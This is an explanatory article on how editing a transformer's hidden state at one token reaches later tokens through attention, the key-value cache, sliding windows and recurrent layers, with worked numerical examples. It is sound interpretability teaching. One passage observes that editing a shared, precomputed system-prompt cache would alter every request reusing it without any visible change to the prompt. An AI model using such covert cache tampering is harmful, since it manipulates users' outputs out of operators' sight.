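# How a hidden-state edit at one token position reaches later tokens through attention

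## Background: hidden states, attention and the key-value cache

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the transformer, the neural-network design that most current language models use. A transformer computes a long list of numbers for each piece of text it processes. Researchers can overwrite one of those lists and see what the model writes afterwards. Some do this to find out where a model stores a fact, others to steer its behaviour without retraining it. Overwriting the list for a single word of the prompt can alter an answer that comes much later. How this happens depends on how a transformer moves information between words and what it keeps from one word to the next.

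### Positions and layers

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. After each layer, the model has one vector per token position, called the hidden state or the residual stream at that position.

A model's hidden states can be pictured as a grid, with one state for each token position (left to right) and layer (bottom to top). *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy prompt of three tokens, "refund order please", and a model whose states have only two numbers each. The top row of the grid might be (0.2, 0.1), (0.4, 0.7) and (1.0, 0.5). The original transformer used 512 numbers per state, and large models now use thousands.

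Each hidden state is identified by its layer and token position, and much of the research examines these states one at a time. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), for example, uses a separate linear probe for each of nine token positions at every fourth layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, fitted to predict some property of the text or of the model's behaviour, in this case whether the model would call an external tool.

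Each layer contains two blocks, attention and a feed-forward network (MLP, for multilayer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the state it received. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Blocks only add to the state, so a vector added at one layer remains in the sum at later layers unless a later block adds its opposite. Real models also rescale the state before each block, but Zhang and colleagues leave that out of their formulas, as is common.

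The MLP multiplies the state by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It uses the same weights at every position, and its only input at each position is that position's state. The MLP can therefore transform information already at a position, but only attention can bring in information from other positions.

### One attention head

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, eight in the original design. A head has three weight matrices, which turn the hidden state h_i at position i into three shorter vectors:

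q_i = h_i W_Q (the query), k_i = h_i W_K (the key), v_i = h_i W_V (the value)

To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query q_i with the key k_j of each position j it may use. It divides by the square root of d, the length of these vectors, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

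The output at position i is Σ_j a_ij v_j, an average of the values v_j with weights a_ij determined by the query and keys. A fourth matrix maps this average back to the full width of the hidden state, and the block adds the result to the state at position i.

Hydari and Iqbal calculate one attention head's output for the last token of "refund order please". Its query is (1, 0), and the three tokens' keys are (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0) and (0.2, 0), so the dot products are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. After division by √2 and the softmax, the weights are 0.309 for "refund", 0.440 for "order" and 0.251 for "please" itself. With values (0.1, 0.8), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), the head's output is about (0.502, 0.436).

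In a language model, an attention head can use only the current position and those before it, so the sums above stop at position i. In practice, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions a weight of exactly zero. This rule is called the causal mask. Because of it, the states at the second token are the same whether the text stops there or continues for another thousand tokens.

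The first transformers represented word order by adding a position vector to each token's starting vector. Zhang and colleagues note that current models typically apply position information to the queries and keys inside each head instead. In these models, the distance between two tokens affects how well a query matches a key, but the model does not apply position information to the values.

At the top of the grid, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In the toy example, four candidate tokens have logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which a softmax turns into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The decoder picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

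### Prefill, decoding and the cache

The causal mask keeps the old columns of the grid the same when a new token is added, so models don't need to recompute them. Instead, they store the keys and values that later tokens will use. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides the work into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the prompt, and every attention layer writes each token's key and value into the key-value cache. The state at the last prompt position then yields the first token of the answer. During decoding, the model handles one token per step. At each layer, it computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token, compares the query with all the stored keys, averages the values, and appends the new key and value to the cache.

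*PrefillShare* (2026) puts a decoding step into one line:

(next token, new cache entries) = F(previous token, cache)

F is the model with its weights fixed, and its only inputs are the token just generated and the cache. The prompt's hidden states are gone by this point, and only their keys and values remain. If someone edits a hidden state during prefill and makes no further changes, the edit can affect a later step only through altered cache entries or altered generated tokens.

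For each token, the cache stores a key vector and a value vector for every key-value head in every layer. Several query heads often share one key-value head to save memory. Li and colleagues consider a model with about 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and vectors of length 128. Its cache holds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token, or 320 KiB at two bytes each, so a prompt of 128K tokens fills about 40 GiB. An edit at one position of such a prompt directly changes at most one part in 131,072 of the cache.

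### Three ways to edit a hidden state

The most common edit is addition. An experimenter picks a direction d, the steering vector, and a strength α, and replaces h with

h' = h + αd

According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers usually find d by running the model on prompts that express the target concept and prompts that do not, then taking the difference between the two mean hidden states. Values of the strength α are hard to compare across papers because d can have any length. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) address this by scaling d so that α = 1 moves a state by the average gap between the two kinds of response they are contrasting, such as honest and dishonest.

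How long the experimenter keeps steering also matters. Herbster and colleagues steer either all tokens or all generated tokens, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) treats steering over a short prefix and steering throughout generation as two settings of the same operation. When the experimenter steers at only one position, the effect on later tokens depends on what they draw from that position. Steering at every token doesn't require this carryover, because each token is edited directly.

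A second kind of edit, activation patching, replaces the state with one that the model computed on other text. Researchers use it mainly to find out which cells matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the second, overwrites one chosen value with its saved counterpart, and checks how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Since the two prompts share their grammar and topic, any movement must come from the difference between the landmarks. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would test for the language of the prompt instead.

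The direction of copying affects the result. Suppose a model needs both component A and component B to produce an answer. Copying A alone from a run that gets the answer right into a run that gets it wrong doesn't restore the answer, because B is still wrong. Copying A from the wrong run into the right one breaks the answer. If either component is enough on its own, the first copy restores the answer and the second doesn't break it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first direction as testing whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the second as testing whether it is necessary to maintain it. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a cell is irrelevant.

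Patching every cell in turn gives a map of the grid. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* shows one for GPT-2 Small on the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary". In the contrasting prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". In the early layers, patching the state at the third name, the only word that differs between the prompts, is enough to switch the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the position where patching switches the answer changes from that name to the final token, because attention heads in those layers have moved the relevant information directly between the two.

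Experiments like these need a finer measure than whether the answer changed. The standard one is the margin, the log-probability of one answer minus that of a rival, in nats (natural-log units). It equals the difference between the two logits, because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels. In the toy example above, the margin between the top two candidates is 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15 nats, which is also the natural log of their probability ratio, 0.637/0.202. Probabilities are a worse guide because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

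In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked the model Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and edited a single MLP activation just before the answer. The model wrote "1" as its first digit with or without the edit. For the second digit, they measured the margin log P(7) − log P(5). On one prompt the edit moved this margin from +0.390 to −0.030, and the answer changed from 17 to 15. On another prompt a slightly stronger edit moved it from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed at 17. Someone who counted only changed answers would have scored the second edit as a failure, even though it shifted the margin by 0.36 nats, close to the first edit's 0.42. The margin also rises when an edit only lowers the probability of the rival answer, so careful experimenters check the two log-probabilities separately.

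The third edit starts from a linear probe and moves the state until the probe gives a chosen reading. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed the idea for image classifiers. A doctor who disagrees with what a network has apparently registered in a chest X-ray could set the concept "fracture" to the correct value and let the rest of the network run from there. Their method looks for the state closest to the original whose probe reading matches the value the doctor wants. In general that requires a numerical search. For a linear probe on a language model there is a formula, which Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, derive as the smallest edit that does the job. Let the probe have weights w and offset b, so that the present score is s = w·h + b, and let t be the target score. Then

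h' = h + ((t − s)/‖w‖²) w

With w = (3, 4), b = 0, h = (1, 0) and t = 13, the present score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, and ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. The multiplier is (13 − 3)/25 = 0.4, so the edit adds 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6) and gives h' = (2.2, 1.6). The new score is 3 × 2.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 13. No smaller edit is possible, because movement at right angles to w adds length without changing the score. If the probe outputs a probability p, the experimenter first converts it to a score, t = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 2.2 for p = 0.9.

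Unlike a fixed steering vector, this edit depends on the state it is applied to. It leaves a state that already scores 13 unchanged and makes a large change to one that scores −50. Cheng and Amo Alonso emphasize this property because it rules out overshooting, and Herbster and colleagues use a version of the same rule that acts only on tokens below a threshold. The rule guarantees that the probe's score at this cell will be 13, but not how the layers above or the tokens to the right will use the new state.

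Suppose a hundred-token prompt mentions the Colosseum and asks for a short description of the building, ending with the city it stands in. At the last token of the name, in some middle layer, an experimenter edits the hidden state until a probe for "is in Paris" gives a high reading. The experimenter makes no further changes after prefill. The model then writes fifty tokens about arches and ticket queues, none of which need to mention a city. Over those fifty steps, each attention head compares its queries with 6,225 cached keys, counting repeats, and only fifty of those comparisons involve the edited position. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) proposes that an edit counts as changing a model's computational state only when a later computation uses the edited value for what it means. When the model names the city, does it write "Paris" or "Rome", and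 what determines the choice?

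## Which later computations an edit can touch

An edit to the hidden state at the Colosseum's name can't affect most of the grid. A transformer's architecture limits which hidden states, keys and values the edit can change, and these limits hold for any prompt. They are simplest in a model with full attention in every layer, where a token can attend to all earlier positions. Many current models don't use full attention in every layer, which changes some of the limits.

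### The injection-depth proposition

*Turbo Connection* (2026) writes the standard transformer as a recurrence. Slightly simplified, the state at position i after layer l is

h_l(i) = Block_l(h_{l−1}(1), …, h_{l−1}(i))

A state depends only on the states one layer down, at the same position and at earlier ones. Suppose an experimenter changes the state at position p after layer l. Because of the causal mask, states at earlier positions stay the same. The keys and values at p in layers 1 to l also stay the same, because they were computed from lower states. Layer l + 1 computes its key and value at p from the edited state, so the keys and values at p can change in that layer and every higher one.

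It is easy to be off by one when identifying the first layer whose keys and values an edit can change. An edit to the output of layer l's MLP comes after that layer's attention has finished, so the first keys and values it can change are those of layer l + 1. An edit to the state that enters layer l changes layer l's own keys and values as well. Some software numbers layers from zero, which can cause the same error.

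Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, state the rule as a proposition about prompts. Their method replaces the worked examples in a prompt with two learned vectors, and they had to choose the depth at which to add them. Depth 0 is the input embeddings, and depth l is the output of layer l. They hold the wording of the answer fixed, so an edit cannot affect later tokens by changing the text that comes before them. A change to the prompt's states at depth l can then act only through the layers above l and the final output step. If l is the last layer, only a change at the final prompt token can affect the answer, and it can affect only the answer's first token.

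By the recurrence above, an edit at depth l leaves the keys and values of layers 1 to l unchanged. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry the edit to another position. The output step handles each position separately, and it turns the state at the final prompt token into scores for the first answer token. The second answer token comes from the state at the first answer token, which the edit did not touch, and the same holds for every later token.

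The argument works for any position, so a last-layer edit can affect only the prediction made at its own position. In the middle of a prompt, that prediction goes unused because the prompt already contains the next token. A last-layer edit at the Colosseum's name would therefore not change the generated text, however strong it was.

The second part of the proposition concerns moving an edit to an earlier layer. The layers that follow a small change to the prompt's states approximately multiply it by a matrix. Because of the causal mask, this matrix has zeros wherever a later position would influence an earlier one. If the blocks on its diagonal, which describe each token's effect on itself, are invertible, so is the whole matrix. To first order, any small change at depth l is then produced by exactly one change at a given earlier depth. Ding and colleagues use this to argue for adding their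 vectors at the input embeddings, where the vectors can act through every layer.

This equivalence covers only the first answer token. The earlier edit also changes keys and values in the layers between the two depths, which later answer tokens can use. Edits at layers 10 and 20 may therefore have the same effect on the first answer token but different effects on the fiftieth. A one-position edit in the middle of a prompt may also have no one-position counterpart at an earlier layer, because the earlier edit spreads to the positions after it. Matching the later edit then generally requires further changes at those positions to cancel the spread.

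### A worked grid

Suppose a model has 6 layers and a text has 4 positions. Positions 1 to 3 are the prompt, and position 4 is the first generated token. An experimenter edits the state at position 2 after layer 3. The table shows which states can differ from those of an unedited run. Position 4 has two columns, one for when the edit changes the token generated there and one for when it doesn't.

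| State after | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4, same token | Position 4, different token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | same | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Layer 5 | same | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Layer 4 | same | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Layer 3 | same | **edited** | same | same | can change |
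| Layer 2 | same | same | same | same | can change |
| Layer 1 | same | same | same | same | can change |
| Embedding | same | same | same | same | changes |
| Keys and values that can change | none | layers 4–6 | layers 5–6 | layers 5–6 | layers 1–6 |

Position 3 can first receive the edit in layer 4, when it attends to the altered key and value at position 2. Its own layer-4 key and value are computed from its unchanged state after layer 3, so it can't pass the edit on until layer 5. Position 4 can receive the edit directly from position 2 in layer 4, 5 or 6, or through position 3, which must receive it in one layer and pass it on in a higher one (4 then 5, 4 then 6, or 5 then 6). This gives six routes to position 4. An edit after layer 5 would have one route, and an edit after layer 6 would have none. In a model with L layers, an edit after layer l can make at most L − l hops between positions.

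The cache route therefore only moves upward. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe this by listing the past states that a token at position t can use in layer l:

R(t, l) = {(t′, l′) : t′ < t, l′ < l}

Cached computation has been called "depth-frozen" because a state that layer l produces is available only to layers above l. The model never caches the output of the top layer.

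*Beyond the Readout* (2026) tracks an edit through the layers of Gemma4-12B-it, a 48-layer model from Google. On addition and subtraction problems, the experimenters edited the final prompt token after layer 43, using states from two answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. They supplied that first digit in every run, then compared the edit's effect at the next position with the natural difference between the two answers, along the directions that separate one digit from another. The cosine similarity was 0.11 at layer 44 and 0.72 at layer 45, with a median of 0.85 in the final layer. Cosine similarity measures only direction, so the edit may still have affected layer 44 despite the low value there. That layer may have picked up information that layer 45 then used to make one digit more likely.

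The last column of the table shows the only way an edit can affect lower layers. If the edit changes the token that the model chooses for position 4, a different embedding enters the first layer, and all six layers compute their keys and values from different inputs. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out that this route can carry little information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits. In the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a hidden state has 5,376 numbers, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). At two bytes each, that is 86,016 bits.

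A result that appears in a late layer can thus come too late for the layers that need it. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that take two steps of recall. The model sometimes finished the first step with too few layers left for the second. Feeding the late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures. A late edit can fail for the same reason, even when the model could have used it well in an earlier layer.

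Some experimental models pass more information from the top layer back to the lower layers at the next token. Wang and colleagues combine each top-layer state with the embedding of the next token, and Tirosh and colleagues feed back a shortened version of the model's next-token probabilities. In both designs, an edit after the last layer can reach every layer of the next token without changing any text. Both groups trained models of up to about a billion parameters this way.

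### Four procedures on the same grid

So far the experimenter has edited one state once, during prefill. Ding and colleagues add their vectors this way and do not add them at generated tokens. Similar-looking procedures change different parts of the cache. The next table uses the same grid and assumes the text does not change.

| Procedure | Keys and values that can change at position 2 | At position 3 | At position 4 |
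|---|---|---|---|
| Edit position 2 once, during prefill | layers 4–6 | layers 5–6 | layers 5–6 |
| Edit position 2 and every later position | layers 4–6 | layers 4–6 | layers 4–6 |
| Write into the finished cache at position 2, in all layers | layers 1–6 | none | layers 2–6 |
| Rebuild the cache from the text, without the edit | none | none | none |

With repeated editing, each steered token can also draw on the altered entries of earlier tokens. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, warn that such changes accumulate across layers and steps until the text deteriorates. In the grid, no altered entry feeds layers 1 to 3, so after layer 3 each state equals its unedited value plus one copy of the vector, even after a thousand steered tokens. The effects can build up only in layers above 3 or through the generated text. Steering at several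 layers removes this limit, because the higher edits are added to states that the lower ones have already changed.

Belitsky and colleagues instead edit the cache itself. They let the model process the prompt, pick one position, and change its key and value in every layer:

K_l' = K_l + c_k S_l^K and V_l' = V_l + c_v S_l^V

The vectors S_l^K and S_l^V are average differences between cached entries from prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each layer needs its own pair because the model has already processed this position, so a change at layer 4 will not carry up to layer 5 there. However, the experimenter can alter keys and values in the lowest layers, which an edit after layer 3 cannot do. On one GPU, generation with this method took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as without steering, while steering at every step took about 15.

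Belitsky and colleagues say that this removes the risk of effects compounding across layers, but that holds only for the edited entries, which stay fixed. Effects can still compound in the tokens that use those entries. Position 4 can pick up the change in layer 1, carry the result into layer 2, and attend to another altered entry there.

Cache edits also differ in timing. The cache entry for the final prompt token is complete only once the model has processed that token, and by then it has computed the scores for the first answer token, so a cache edit at that position would come too late to affect them. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. The model processes this token after the edit and predicts the first answer token from it. The model does not reprocess the prompt tokens between the edited position and the added token,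 so their entries remain stale, as *Contiguity, Not Importance* (2026) describes for edited documents.

The last procedure often happens by accident. Serving software may discard a conversation's cache to free memory, then recompute it from the text when the user returns. If the experimenter's code is no longer running, the model computes ordinary keys and values at position 2, which closes the cache route. When Huang and Liu restored the original cache entries at the edited position in Qwen3-4B, they got exactly the unedited result. However, any words the model wrote because of the edit stay in the conversation, so the text route stays open. Code that steers only generated tokens can also fail during the recomputation, because the model's earlier answer is now processed as part of a prompt.

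An edit can also accidentally affect other requests. Belitsky and colleagues note that an operator can compute the cache for a shared system prompt once and reuse it for many requests. If someone edits that stored cache, the edit affects every request that reuses it, and no one can detect this from the prompt's wording.

### Sliding windows

In a sliding-window layer, a token can attend only to a fixed number of recent positions. A later token can use the edited key and value directly in such a layer only if the layer is above the edit and the edited position is within the token's window. According to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, 50 of Gemma 4 31B's 60 layers have a window of 1,024 tokens, and the other 10 are global, meaning that they have no such limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alternates between sliding-window and global layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

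*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model with a much shorter window. Of its 32 layers, 27 have a window of 128 tokens, and the other five (layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30) are global. Suppose an experimenter edits the Colosseum's name after layer 20, and the model names the city 130 tokens later. Of the twelve layers above the edit, only layers 24 and 30 can use the edited entry directly at that distance. The others can still relay the edit through tokens in between. For example, a token 100 positions after the name can pick up the edit in layer 21 and pass it on in layer 22 to tokens whose windows don't include the name.

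If the experimenter makes the edit after layer 30, only two layers remain, and both have the short window. The window includes the current token, so each layer can carry the edit's effect forward at most 127 positions. Through the cache, the effect can therefore reach at most 254 positions past the name. Any influence beyond that must come through the text.

*Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) directly measures the effect of distance. In Gemma-4-12B, 40 of the 48 layers have a 1,024-token attention window. The experimenters kept two cached entries, one holding the answer to a question and the other a decoy, and either left them at their original positions or packed them close to the question. Once the original distance to the answer passed 1,024 tokens, the two arrangements agreed much less often on the most likely next token, and the gap between their logits grew about tenfold.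 The same stored keys and values had different effects depending on how many layers could use them.

### Shared and repeated layers

The smallest Gemma 4 models save memory differently. *Gemma 4* (2026) explains that their upper layers compute no keys or values of their own and instead reuse those of the last lower layer with the same kind of attention. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), 20 of the 35 layers in E2B and 18 of the 42 in E4B do this. Only the first 15 layers of E2B therefore add to the cache. Editing a prompt token's hidden state after layer 15 changes no cached entry, so the last-layer case of the proposition applies even though 20 layers remain. In E4B, it applies from layer 24.

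LucasWilkinson (2026), in *[Gemma4] Enable Fast Prefill Optimization*, describes an option in the serving program vLLM that saves time by having the sharing layers skip the prompt tokens during prefill. Earlier prompt tokens therefore have no hidden state in those layers to edit.

Layers do not always run in numerical order. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, GLM-5.4 has 78 layers but runs layers 27 to 54 twice, for 106 layer applications per token. An edit after layer 40 on the first pass can therefore change what layer 27 computes on the second. The upward rule still holds if "above" means later in the order of computation.

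### Recurrent layers

Other models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones, which keep a single matrix of fixed size in place of a growing cache. In the simplest version, linear attention, each token adds the product of its key and value to this matrix S, and a query retrieves a result from it. In the notation of *HydraHead* (2026),

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ and y_t = S_tᵀ q_t

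An edit at position p changes one of the terms in this sum, so it can still affect later tokens, but p no longer has its own entry. Huang and Liu swapped the old key and value back in. An experimenter can't simply do that here, because the matrix has mixed them with those of every other token.

Gated DeltaNet, a common recurrent layer, also removes old content:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

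The number α_t, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything in the matrix. The factor in brackets removes part of what the matrix holds under the current key, to make room for the new value. Let D_t be the difference between the edited and unedited matrices. In the first layer above the edit, later tokens have the same inputs in both runs, so their new terms cancel and leave

D_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) D_{t−1}

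With α_t fixed at 0.99, at most 37% of the original difference remains after 100 tokens, and less than 1% after 500. A later token with a similar key removes more of the difference. In a full-attention layer, the edited key and value stay unchanged for as long as the cache exists, although later tokens may give them little weight.

Hybrid models, which combine recurrent and attention layers, keep some of that lasting access. SemiAnalysis reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, from August 2026, has 48 recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) layers and 16 attention layers. The related Qwen3-Next repeats three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer, according to Raschka's *hybrid attention*. If Qwen3.8 uses the same order, an edit after layer 40 leaves 24 layers above it, and only 6 of those are attention layers, which keep a separate entry for the edited position.

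The recurrent layers also change where later tokens find information. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, studied texts in which "Anna Oslo" appears early and a later "Anna" should lead the model to "Oslo", which it has to find by the name before it. In hybrids, the recurrent layers carry information about the first "Anna" one position forward, into the key that the next attention layer computes at "Oslo". Disrupting this step in Qwen3.5-4B cut the margin for the right answer by 1.44 nats, and restoring only that key recovered 1.42 of them. Restoring the value at "Oslo", the later token's query or a key elsewhere recovered much less. An edit at the first "Anna" might therefore affect the answer mainly through the key at "Oslo".

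## How a later token reads the edit: keys and values

Editing the hidden state at one token position changes the key and value that each attention head in the next layer computes there. The key determines the position's weight in a later token's attention, and the value determines what that weight adds to the later token's state. A short formula gives the combined effect for one head and one later token.

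### One head and one edited position

If an experimenter adds a vector r to the hidden state at one position, an attention head's key there changes by r W_K and its value by r W_V. Before the edit, a later token with query q attended to this position with weight a. The head's output at that later token was then a v + (1 − a) v_rest, where v is the edited position's old value and v_rest is the weighted average of the values at all other positions.

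The new key shifts the position's match score by

δ = q · (r W_K) / √d

where d is again the length of the query. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the position's weight grows by a factor of e^δ relative to every other position. Its new weight is

a' = a e^δ / (1 − a + a e^δ)

The other weights all shrink or grow by one common factor, so v_rest stays the same. Subtracting the old output from the new one gives

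change in output = (a' − a)(v − v_rest) + a' r W_V

The first term comes from giving the old value more or less weight. The second is the new content, scaled by the new weight.

If a = 0.05 and δ = 0, the weight stays at 0.05, and the later token receives 5% of the change in value. If e^δ = 4 instead, the weight rises to 0.2/1.15, or about 0.174, and the later token receives about 17% of the change.

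The two terms can push the output in opposite directions. In the Colosseum example, suppose one number in the head's output is positive for "Paris" and negative for "Rome". The value at the name is −1, the edit adds 2 to it, and the other values average 0. Before the edit, the output is −0.050.

| e^δ | New weight a' | First term (reweighting) | Second term (new content) | Output after the edit |
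|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.013 | +0.037 | +0.026 | +0.013 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0 | +0.100 | +0.050 |
| 4 | 0.174 | −0.124 | +0.348 | +0.174 |
| 100 | 0.840 | −0.790 | +1.681 | +0.840 |

When the key change raises the attention weight, it also amplifies the old value, which favours "Rome", and this cancels part of the new content. When it lowers the weight, both terms are positive but small. In the top row, more than half of the change comes from removing "Rome", and after the edit the position contributes almost nothing in favour of "Paris".

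The formula is exact in the first layer above the edit. If the text is the same, the later token's query and all the other keys and values in that layer match the unedited run. In higher layers they may differ, because the edit has affected other positions by then.

### Edits that a head ignores

The head's output barely changes if the head gives the edited position almost no weight and the new key doesn't raise that weight. At a weight of 0.001, a later token receives a thousandth of the change in value. To raise the weight to one half, the new key must multiply the position's exponentiated score by 999, which requires δ = 6.9. If the position lies outside the head's window, its weight is zero whatever its key.

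The edit doesn't change a head's output for any query if r W_K and r W_V are both zero. Many edits meet this condition, because keys and values are much shorter than hidden states. In the original transformer, a state has 512 numbers, and a head's key and value have 64 each. Together, a head's key and value can depend on at most 128 independent directions of the state, which leaves at least 384 that affect neither. The layer's other heads have their own projections, so an edit that has no effect through one head may have a large effect through another.

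Some edits affect only one of the two terms. If W_V maps r to zero, the edit changes the position's weight but not its content. If W_K maps r to zero, the reverse is true. The key change can also be orthogonal to one later token's query but not to another's, in which case the edit changes the weight only for the second token.

Attention weights also stay the same if every key changes by the same vector. *DISCO* (2025) proves this by showing that every score shifts by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. A key change therefore affects the weights only if it differs between positions. An edit at one position always creates such a difference, while adding one vector at every position mostly doesn't. For values, steering every position adds all of r W_V to the attention output, because the weights sum to one. Steering a single position with a weight of 0.05 adds a twentieth of that.

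Results from steering at every position may therefore not carry over to single edits. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered models towards or away from refusal at every token. Freezing all attention scores at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. It would probably reduce performance more for an edit at one position, where no matching changes at other positions cancel the change to the key.

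### Normalization and very large edits

The formulas so far leave out that a layer rescales the hidden state to a standard length before attention. Most current models divide the state by the root mean square of its numbers, then multiply each number by a learned gain. If n(h) is the result, the formula for the change in output still holds with n(h + r) − n(h) in place of r.

This step limits what a large edit can do. Suppose a state has length 100 and the experimenter adds a vector at right angles to it. After rescaling to length 1, and ignoring the gains, the state has these components:

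| Length of the edit | Component along the edit | Component along the original state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.010 |

At a length of 1,000, the edit is so much larger than the original content there that the head computes the position's key and value almost entirely from the edit. Little about the Colosseum remains in either. Making the edit another ten times longer hardly changes them. Without normalization, δ would keep growing with the edit's length, and the position would get nearly all of a later token's attention or nearly none.

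Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, use the same property to derive how next-token probabilities behave as the steering strength goes to infinity. Each later block receives a normalized state, so what it adds stays bounded however large the edit is. In this limit, these additions become negligible beside the edit at the edited position, and the prediction there depends only on the edit's direction.

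A huge edit can therefore do very different damage depending on its position. At the last prompt token, it determines the first word of the answer. In the middle of the prompt, the ruined prediction goes unused, and the edit reaches later tokens only through attention, which reads a normalized version of the hidden state. If later tokens attend little to that position, the model may continue quite normally.

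The effect doesn't always rise steadily towards its limit. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as the edit gets stronger. Only the tokens most strongly associated with the target concept keep becoming more likely. Tests on larger language models showed the same pattern.

Normalization discards a state's length and keeps its direction, which seems to hold most of the information about concepts. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares linear probes trained on raw states, on normalized states and on lengths alone, and the results support this view. An edit's effect still depends on the state's original length, because adding a fixed vector turns a short state further than a long one. For example, an edit of length 50 at right angles to the state turns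 a state of length 50 by 45 degrees, but a state of length 200 by only 14 degrees.

A model's learned gains or unusually long states may also weaken an edit at particular layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained individually for layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than those for neighbouring layers. To find out why, the researchers trained further vectors for each step between the MLPs of layers 24 and 25. A vector inserted just after layer 25's input normalization worked about as well as one at the next layer, so the loss came from passing through that normalization.

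### Rotary position encoding

Keys are also harder to edit than values because they carry position information. Most current models add it with rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. Position then affects the match between a query and a key only through the difference between their rotation angles.

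If the experimenter edits a hidden state, the model computes the new key from it and rotates that key correctly, but the score change δ now depends on the distance to the later token. For a pair of dimensions that rotates by one radian per token, a key change that would raise the score by 1 at distance zero lowers it by 0.99 at distance three, because cos(3) = −0.99. A head sums over many pairs, most of which rotate more slowly, so the total varies less. The value change is the same at every distance.

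Editing the cache directly is riskier because the stored keys have usually already been rotated. If the experimenter records a key difference at position 10 and adds it to the key at position 13, the added vector is off by three radians (172 degrees) in the fast pair, so it points almost opposite to the intended direction there.

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, ran into this problem when he tried to make models write more defensive code, with error handling and input checks. He built caches from pairs of good and bad code examples and added the difference, times a strength α, to the cache of a fresh prompt. When he changed both keys and values, only 27% of the outputs were coherent at α = 1.0. He attributes this to the rotation, and then changed only the values. The next table gives his scores for defensive coding, from 0 to 9, and the share of syntactically valid outputs over 15 coding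 tasks.

| α (values only) | Score: Qwen3-8B | Score: Llama-3.1-8B | Valid: Qwen3-8B | Valid: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 1.93 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.93 | 20% | 100% |
| 5.0 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 27% | 93% |

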